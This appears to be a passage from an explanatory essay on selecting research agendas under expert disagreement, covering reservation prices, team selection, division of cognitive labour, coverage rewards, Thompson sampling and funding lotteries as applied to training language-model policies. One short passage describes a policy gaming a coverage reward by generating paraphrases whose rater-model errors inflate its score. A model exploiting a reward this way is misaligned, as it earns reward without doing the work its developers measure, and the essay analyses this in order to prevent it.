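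Weitzman gives each option a reservation price, the value of the best result so far at which the option is only just worth trying. Ignoring delays, it is the $z$ at which the expected improvement, $\mathbb{E}[\max(X - z, 0)]$, equals the cost of the trial. The best plan tries options from the highest reservation price to the lowest and stops once the best result exceeds the reservation price of every remaining option.

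Suppose each idea in the example has the value that a randomly chosen rater gave it, and a trial reveals that value. The reservation prices are then:

| Idea | Cost of 0.2 | Cost of 0.5 | Cost of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.8 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 6.3 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| C | 9.3 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| D | 8.3 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| E | 8.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

When trials cost little, the team should try all three contested ideas (C, D and E) before A. At a cost of 0.5 per trial, it should still try C and D before A but leave E until last, and at 1.5 it should start with A. Low scores matter little. For example, if C's critics gave it 0 instead of 4, its reservation price at a cost of 0.5 would still be 8.3, because the team would discard a result of either 0 or 4.

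Weitzman assumes that the team tries one option at a time, that the options' values are independent and that nobody can abandon a project halfway. He says the rule doesn't generalize easily when such assumptions fail. They often fail in research agendas, because laboratories work in parallel and one result can change the prospects of another project.

Kleinberg and Raghu (2015), in *Team Performance with Test Scores*, study how to choose a team of $k$ people who work in parallel when only the best member's result counts. Choosing the people with the highest expected results can do $k$ times worse than the best choice. For example, if ten people each reliably produce slightly more than 1, their best result is slightly more than 1. If ten others each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a million, each person's expected result is only 1, but the group's expected best result is almost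 10.

Kleinberg and Raghu propose scoring each candidate by potential instead, meaning the candidate's expected best result from $k$ tries. If members' results are independent, a team chosen this way always performs within a constant factor of the best possible team, whatever the team's size. They prove only that this factor is less than 30, which does not guarantee a near-optimal team.

For a team of four, the potential scores are 8.6 for C, 7.8 for D, 7.0 for A, 6.5 for B and 4.1 for E. The test ranks C and D above A, but it also ranks B above E, even though B adds nothing to the coverage of a set that includes A. The test does not account for this because it scores each idea separately.

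Kleinberg and Raghu prove that no test of individuals can always select a good team. In their example, each candidate brings a set of perspectives, and a team's value is the number of distinct perspectives its members bring. Candidates belong to families whose members have nearly the same perspectives. For any test, there is a pool in which the ten top scorers all come from one family and bring 11 perspectives in total, while ten people from different families would bring 100.

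Any reward that scores research ideas one at a time can fail in the same way. If a policy generated a second version of C with the same supporters, both versions would have a 0.8 quantile of 10 and rank above D. An agenda that included both would waste a place on the second version.

### Dividing labour among rival approaches

Philosophers of science have also asked whether every scientist in a community should work on the theory that most evidence favours. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that a community may do better if a minority stays with the less supported theory.

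Suppose ten laboratories are working on a problem and exactly one of two approaches can solve it. The popular approach has a 70% chance of being the right one and its rival has a 30% chance. Each laboratory on the right approach independently has a 30% chance of finding the solution. If $m$ laboratories work on the popular approach, the chance that someone succeeds is

$$0.7\,(1 - 0.7^m) + 0.3\,(1 - 0.7^{10-m})$$

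If all ten laboratories work on the popular approach, the chance of success is 68%. The chance is highest, at 85%, when six work on the popular approach and four on its rival. The community would therefore benefit from having four laboratories work on the rival even if every scientist agreed that it was probably wrong.

This creates an incentive problem, because a laboratory that only wants to be on the right side would join the majority. Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that science partly solves this problem by crediting whoever makes a discovery first. In the example, laboratories on a crowded approach have to compete for credit. If all the laboratories on the right approach are equally likely to be first, the whole group settles into a split of eight and two. That split is less even than the ideal one, but it raises the chance of success to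 81%.

These models assume that scientists know roughly how likely each approach is to succeed and how many colleagues are working on it. Kitcher also raises the worry that there may be no objective measure of a theory's support, since reasonable people may disagree about which problems matter or what counts as solving them. Experts who score research proposals disagree in the same way, so a developer who turns 30% support into a 30% chance of being right is making a strong assumption.

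Michael Weisberg says in the project description *Division of Cognitive Labor* that he and Ryan Muldoon have criticised the models of Kitcher and Strevens. Their alternative represents research approaches as points on a landscape, where height is the value of the results and scientists learn the terrain only by exploring it. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* compares three ways for simulated scientists to search this landscape. Those who avoided approaches that others had already tried did much better than those who followed their colleagues. How far this result applies to a real field depends on how closely its landscape resembles the simulated one.

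Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) simulates scientists who choose between two methods and learn from their own and their colleagues' results. When everyone sees every result at once, a few unlucky experiments can make the whole community abandon the better method. Limiting communication helps because some scientists keep testing the better method, and this diversity only has to last until the evidence is good enough to choose. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later showed that the benefit of limiting communication disappears under many of the model's settings and is largest when the methods are hard to tell apart.

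Real communities also can't reassign people as freely as these models do. *Some Remarks on the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015) discusses the practical difficulties of moving scientists from one method to another and argues that institutions play a major part in how a field divides its work. A language model can switch approaches easily, but the people and equipment needed to carry out its proposals can't.

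### Different topics, same supporters

The easiest kind of diversity to measure is the difference between the proposals themselves. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find promising molecules and proteins for laboratory tests. The researchers take the exponential of each candidate's predicted score, which gives the best candidates extra weight, and look for the set of a given size with the highest average. Every pair of candidates in the set must differ by more than a chosen minimum distance.

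This rule makes sense for molecules because similar molecules tend to fail for similar reasons. For research ideas, it would remove close copies such as B. But it doesn't account for who supports an idea, so distance between proposals can be a poor guide to coverage.

Two ecology proposals, one for a mathematical model of coral reefs and the other for a model of bird migration, have almost no words in common, yet the same theorists may like both and the same field biologists may dislike both. A randomized trial of a drug and a study of the same drug using existing patient records could have nearly identical descriptions but appeal to different groups of medical researchers. A rule that selects for diversity of wording or topic would keep both ecology proposals and might discard one of the drug studies.

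Counting each idea's supporters isn't enough either, because two ideas may have the same supporters. If D's 9s had come from raters 1–3, who already support C, adding D to an agenda with A and C would leave coverage at 7.9 instead of raising it to 8.5.

Pushing for varied proposals can also produce weak ones. Jiralerspong and colleagues show that a popular method, which samples objects in proportion to the exponential of their scores, can pick mostly mediocre objects when there are enough of them. Suppose one idea has a score of 7 and a million others have a score of 2. The method would propose the best idea about once in 6,700 attempts. Coverage avoids this problem because a mediocre idea adds nothing if the set already contains a better one for every rater.

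### What coverage costs

The calculations above assume that an idea is worth as much in a large agenda as it would be alone. With a fixed budget, each added project leaves less for the others. A and C together have a coverage of 7.9 when fully funded, but if sharing the budget lowers both ideas' scores by one point, the coverage falls to 6.9, and the team should have funded only A. Some projects lose much more when they are only partly funded. Half of a particle detector, for example, is worth less than half as much as a whole one.

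Coverage can also keep ideas that few people want. E adds 0.3 because rater 10 likes it, and the 1s from the other nine raters don't reduce that gain. A developer can set a minimum gain and stop adding ideas when none reaches it. With a minimum of 0.5, the agenda would include A, C and D but not E. This saves money, but it again leaves out the lone expert, who might have been right.

Errors in the rater models can make extra ideas look useful when they aren't. Suppose a policy writes ten paraphrases of A, and each rater model's scores for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Taking each rater's highest predicted score gives a coverage of about 7.8, although the true figure is 7. Training would reward the policy for rewording the same idea. Grouping paraphrases and averaging their scores before taking the maximum would remove much of this false gain.

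The larger difficulty is knowing which result to keep. If the raters represent rival hypotheses, the expected value of 8.8 for A, C, D and E depends on finding out which rater was right. Suppose the projects end with no clear result, everyone keeps their original opinion, and a committee chooses one project by average score. It will choose A, which is worth 7, and the money spent on the other three will have been wasted. A faster program or a proof that a computer can check avoids this problem, and a good clinical trial often does. A new interpretation of a war's causes probably doesn't, so an agenda of such work is worth its coverage only if each group of historians can use the work it values without the others' agreement.

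## Posterior sampling and learning from results

A varied agenda is worthwhile only if someone finds out which rater was right. In posterior sampling, a developer draws one of several hypotheses at random according to their current odds, tries the idea that looks best under it, and uses the result to update the odds before choosing the next idea. Contested ideas get tested this way, and they are chosen less often if they keep failing.

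The method is also called Thompson sampling, after William R. Thompson of Yale's pathology department. In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (1933), Thompson wrote that his interest in the problem came from research planning, and he saw no objection to using even a little data to guide a decision that couldn't wait for more. According to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), he designed the method to divide experimental effort between two options in clinical trials, and academics then largely ignored it for decades.

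### How Thompson sampling works

The method repeats four steps:

1. Give each hypothesis about what works a probability.
2. Draw one hypothesis at random, using those probabilities.
3. Take the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
4. Observe the result and update the probabilities with Bayes' rule.

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the observed result under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so they add up to 1.

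Russo and colleagues illustrate Thompson sampling with three options. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, the second in 400 of 1,000 and the third in 2 of 5. A greedy rule, which always takes the option with the best record, would keep choosing the first and never test whether the third is better. A rule that sometimes picks at random would test the second and third equally often, although the second is almost certainly worse than the first. Thompson sampling chooses each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the evidence so far. That is 82% for the first, 18% for the third and almost zero for the second.

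Its main guarantee concerns regret, the total shortfall from always choosing the best option. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) proves that over $T$ trials of $N$ options, expected regret is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{N T \ln T}$$

This grows more slowly than the number of trials, so the average loss per trial shrinks toward zero. Going from 100 trials to 10,000 cuts the bound on the average loss by a factor of about seven. The guarantee assumes that each option's success rate stays fixed and that every trial produces a clear result.

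### What the beliefs are about

The same expert scores can be used to form very different hypotheses. Suppose the hypotheses are about each idea's mean score among all qualified experts. C's ten scores average 5.8 with a standard error of 0.87, so a draw for C's mean would exceed A's 7 about 8% of the time. With a hundred scores split in the same way, the standard error would fall to 0.27, and C's draw would exceed 7 less than once in 100,000. As scores accumulate, the policy settles on A, however much the experts disagree.

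Suppose instead that each rater is a hypothesis about what the ideas are truly worth, and that all ten start with equal weight. The developer draws a rater, and the policy proposes that rater's favourite. It then proposes A, C and D 30% of the time each and E 10% of the time. It never proposes B, which is nobody's favourite. The average score of its proposals falls from 7 to

$$0.3 \times 7 + 0.3 \times 5.8 + 0.3 \times 5.5 + 0.1 \times 1.9 = 5.68$$

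The missing 1.32 points are the price of exploration.

The developer has to draw the rater before the policy writes its proposal, because if a randomly drawn rater scores a finished proposal, the expected reward is still the mean score. To get the 30–30–30–10 split, the developer could name the drawn rater in the prompt and reward the policy with that rater's model, or train a separate policy for each rater and choose among them at random.

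### Updating on a result

Now suppose a team tries C and it fails. The models of C's three supporters had given failure a probability of 0.5, and the other seven models had given it 0.9. The supporters' joint weight falls from 0.30 to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.15}{0.78} \approx 0.19$$

The other raters' weights rise in proportion. The policy's next proposal then follows the new weights:

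| Idea | Before the trial | After C fails | After C succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 35% | 14% |
| B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 30% | 19% | 68% |
| D | 30% | 35% | 14% |
| E | 10% | 12% | 5% |

One failure isn't enough to discard C, because its supporters never claimed it would probably work on the first attempt. Four independent failures in a row would reduce the supporters' weight to about 4%. A success on the first attempt moves the odds much further than a failure does, because most raters thought success was very unlikely.

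E's share also rises, from 10% to 12%, although nobody has tested E. Rater 10, whose favourite is E, gained weight by correctly predicting that C would fail. This makes sense if a rater who judged C well is also likely to judge E well. But most research attempts fail, so a rater who is pessimistic about everyone else's ideas would gain influence without showing any insight into their own.

A developer can avoid most of this by holding separate beliefs about each idea. C is then worth 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 4, D is worth 9 with probability 0.3, and so on. Drawing a value for each idea independently and proposing the highest gives A 44% of the proposals, C about 29%, D 19% and E 9%. After C fails, A rises to 51% and D to 22%, C drops to 18%, and E stays at about 9%. A gets more proposals than it did when each rater was a complete hypothesis, because seven of the ten raters always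 had a contested favourite, whereas C, D and E can now all get low values in the same draw.

### A lottery over raters

Without results, the weights never change and the method is only a lottery over raters. Voting theorists call this rule random dictatorship, since it draws one ballot at random and picks that voter's first choice. In 1977 the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, with three or more options, no other rule treats all voters alike, never rewards a false ballot and always picks an option if everyone ranks it first. Raters gain nothing by exaggerating because only their favourite counts, so rater 7's top score of 7 has as much influence as rater 1's top score of 10.

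However, all the raters, including those whose favourites the lottery protects, would give higher scores on average if the policy always proposed A. Every rater would score A at 7. Under the lottery, C's supporters would give an average of 6.4, D's supporters 6.1, rater 10 would give 5.5 and the remaining three 4.6.

The lottery's advantage appears when a team collects many proposals. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that repeatedly sampling from a mixture of policies preserves a population's diversity, and suggests that this is particularly valuable in creative work. A team that collected 20 proposals from the lottery would have an 88% chance of seeing E at least once, but would still have to decide what to do with it.

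Research funders also use lotteries, but they draw an application instead of a judge. Wang describes a scheme at the Health Research Council of New Zealand that selects applications by ballot after peer reviewers have screened them. Applicants to the scheme favoured randomization by about two to one. In another survey, scientists generally rejected a pure lottery but accepted one that followed screening.

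Wang credits Avin (2019) with arguing in detail that randomization protects unconventional work. Once an odd proposal enters a draw, it has the same chance as a conventional one, even if reviewers dislike it. But reviewers can still keep it out of the draw. If a funder admitted ideas with a mean score of at least 5, A, B, C and D would each have a 25% chance, and the winner's score would average 6.2, higher than the 5.68 from the lottery over raters. At a minimum of 6, only A and B would enter, and the draw would no longer protect unconventional work. E would enter only if the funder barely filtered.

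Another argument for lotteries, unrelated to unconventional work, is that rankings near the funding line are unreliable. Wang cites a reanalysis of Australian panel scores in which 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have lost with different reviewers. In the United States, extra stimulus money once paid for 165 heart, lung and blood grants below the usual line. Their citation impact per dollar was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants above it. This doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good, but it suggests that drawing lots among close competitors wouldn't lose much. It doesn't support drawing lots among proposals that most reviewers scored very low.

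### Language models that learn from trials

The most direct attempt to train a language model this way is Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. Ordinary Thompson sampling has to find the best action under each draw, which is impossible to do exactly when the options are all the texts a model could write. They instead train the model to propose each candidate about as often as that candidate is likely to be the best. The objective is

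$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, \mu(y) + \sigma(y)\sqrt{-2 \ln \pi(y)} \,\right]$$

where $\mu(y)$ is the predicted reward of candidate $y$ and $\sigma(y)$ is the reward model's uncertainty about it. The second term is an exploration bonus that grows as a candidate becomes rarer. With $\sigma$ at 1, a candidate that the policy proposes half the time gets a bonus of 1.2, and one that it proposes 1% of the time gets 3.0. Under the expected-score objective, a candidate gets no such help as training makes it rarer.

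The bonus depends on uncertainty that evidence can remove. If the developer has collected enough ratings to know every idea's mean score, $\sigma$ is zero everywhere and the formula becomes the expected-score objective, which leads back to A. If $\sigma$ were instead the spread between raters, the policy would keep exploring ideas that had already failed many times, because that spread doesn't shrink as trials accumulate.

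Menet and colleagues tested the method on rewriting answers to frequently asked questions, searching for heat-stable proteins and designing quantum circuits. On all three tasks, it found good solutions with fewer evaluations than either a version trained on expected reward or one that added a bonus for randomness. A program computed the rewards, using a text-similarity score, a formula for protein stability and a simulation of the circuit. The method could therefore run many more trials than a research group could.

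The method also depended heavily on the model's starting policy. In the circuit task, leaving the number of qubits out of the prompt made the results much worse. Updating the model too fast helped at first but later erased useful knowledge from its original training. In theory, the method can still find a contested idea that is very rare in the starting policy, but only with more training.

Other systems are closer to choosing research questions. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) describes a research agent that keeps weighted counts of the evidence for and against each hypothesis. For hypothesis $h$, it draws

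$$\theta_h \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_h, \beta_h)$$

where $\alpha_h$ is a starting count plus the supporting evidence and $\beta_h$ a starting count plus the contradicting evidence. It then pursues the hypotheses with the highest draws. If both starting counts are 1, a hypothesis with three pieces of supporting evidence and one against has an average draw of 0.67. An untested one still beats it a third of the time. The agent also sets aside some places for hypotheses whose evidence is ambiguous. Its beliefs concern what experiments found, so an unpopular hypothesis isn't at a disadvantage unless the evidence goes against it.

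*Ballad* (2026) includes Thompson sampling among its rules for choosing which language model should write the next problem-solving heuristic. It tries every model a fixed number of times before sampling begins, so that poor early results don't rule a model out. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) replaces the probabilities in Thompson sampling with a written summary of what an agent knows and what it is unsure about. The paper reports that the agent explores as efficiently as the original algorithm, but acknowledges a loss of statistical rigour. A written summary can handle hypotheses that nobody can put into numbers, which would include many research proposals, but the regret bound no longer applies.

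### Slow results and botched attempts

Research produces few results, and slowly. In the five-idea example, it would take about 32 projects on average for C to fail four times in a row, because the policy proposes C less often after each failure. This assumes that trials of the other ideas don't change C's weight. If each project took two years and they ran one after another, that would take more than sixty years. With five options, ten trials and a constant of 1, the regret bound guarantees nothing, because it allows an average loss of 1.07 on a scale where the worst possible loss is 1.

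Russo and colleagues warn that Thompson sampling may do badly when time is short, because it uses trials to look for the best option when it already has a good one. A lab with five ideas and money for three projects may do better to stick with the best of the first few it tries. Running projects in parallel saves time but not money. In the protein task, Menet and colleagues found that testing up to 16 candidates at once took fewer rounds to reach a given result, but slightly more tests in total.

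A failure may also reflect problems with the team more than with the idea. Suppose half of all attempts fail because of a contaminated sample, a coding error or a lost grant. C would then fail 75% of the time even if its supporters were right. Under Bayes' rule, that record would fit the critics' predicted failure rate of 90% better than the supporters' 50%. The team would therefore become more certain that the supporters were wrong as it kept testing C.

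The remedy is to include the risk of a botched attempt in every hypothesis's predictions. The predicted failure rates then become 75% and 95%, and a single failure lowers C's share to 25% instead of 19%. Better still, the team could find out why the attempt failed. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026), a framework for training research agents, separates lessons about hypotheses from lessons about how the research is done. It credits hypotheses according to scientific assessments of documented contributions, and uses recurring failures to improve the research workflow. In a long human project, someone would have to judge whether the hypothesis or the execution was at fault, and supporters and critics may disagree.

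Many results are too ambiguous for a program to classify as success or failure, so experts have to judge them. This need not bring back the problem of consensus, because judging a finished study isn't the same as judging a proposal. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) models scientists who value a study by how much it changes beliefs. In its example, 70% of a field is almost certain that there is no life on Mars, the other 30% is almost certain that there is, and a mission could settle the question. A scientist in the minority expects the result to change the minds of 70% of the field, while one in the majority expects it to change only 30%. Reviewing finished studies would therefore reward a minority that turned out to be right. A developer who must rely on expert opinion should collect it again once the results are in.

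### Tests that nobody ranks first

The Mars example also shows a weakness of Thompson sampling. If reviewers score the mission by how much they expect to learn themselves, everyone gives it 0, because each is sure it would only confirm what they already believe. Whichever reviewer the developer draws, the policy will propose something else, even though the mission would end the dispute. If reviewers consider what their colleagues would learn, the average score rises to $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, and the mission could be some reviewer's top choice.

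Russo and colleagues give a more extreme case. One of $k$ options gives a reward and the others don't, while an extra option never gives the highest reward but immediately reveals which option does. Thompson sampling never tries the extra option because it isn't the best choice under any hypothesis. With $k = 100$, it would need about fifty tries on average to find the right option, whereas trying the extra option once would have been enough.

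The system in *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) keeps a set of candidate explanations, runs the experiment on which their predictions disagree most, and then drops those that fit the new data poorly. In the five-idea example, a rule like this would test C or E early and never test A, because all ten raters agree about A and its result would add no information. Thompson sampling, by contrast, initially gives A 30% of its trials. But a rule that selects only for disagreement ignores whether an experiment is likely to produce anything useful, so it suits cheap preliminary tests better than large projects.

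### Raters who share a mistake

Weighting the ten raters equally treats them as separate sources of evidence. If raters 1–3 all learned their views from the same adviser, their agreement about C may represent one opinion. Counting it once leaves eight hypotheses, and C's initial share drops from 30% to 12.5%. Three people who reached the same conclusion independently would deserve more weight, but the scores would be the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the developer would need to know where the raters trained, what evidence they have seen and how often they have been wrong together. Recruiting more raters doesn't fix this, since ten more students of the same adviser would only increase C's share.

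Every hypothesis may also be false. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) works out what Thompson sampling does in that case. For example, two schools might each predict that their own method is worth 8 and their rival's is worth 3. Individual results vary randomly around each method's true value.

If the methods are worth 7 and 6, each school predicts its own method's results better than its rival does. Whichever method gets ahead early produces more evidence in its favour, and the policy eventually settles permanently on one method, which may be the worse one. If the methods are worth 5 and 4, both schools have overrated their own methods. Each trial of one school's method tends to support the other school, so the policy keeps switching between the two however many results come in. In both cases the average loss need not shrink to zero, so the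 usual guarantee fails.

Dai and colleagues suggest that with many candidate models, settling on one or a few should be more common than endless switching. A developer with dozens of rater models would probably see the policy become confident, and might conclude that it had found the right experts. The weights can't reveal this error because they only show how well each rater does relative to the others. The developer should also check how well the leading rater's model predicts new results, and include one hypothesis that makes vague predictions about every idea. If that hypothesis starts to gain weight, the specific predictions are doing worse than the vague ones, and the developer needs raters with different ideas.
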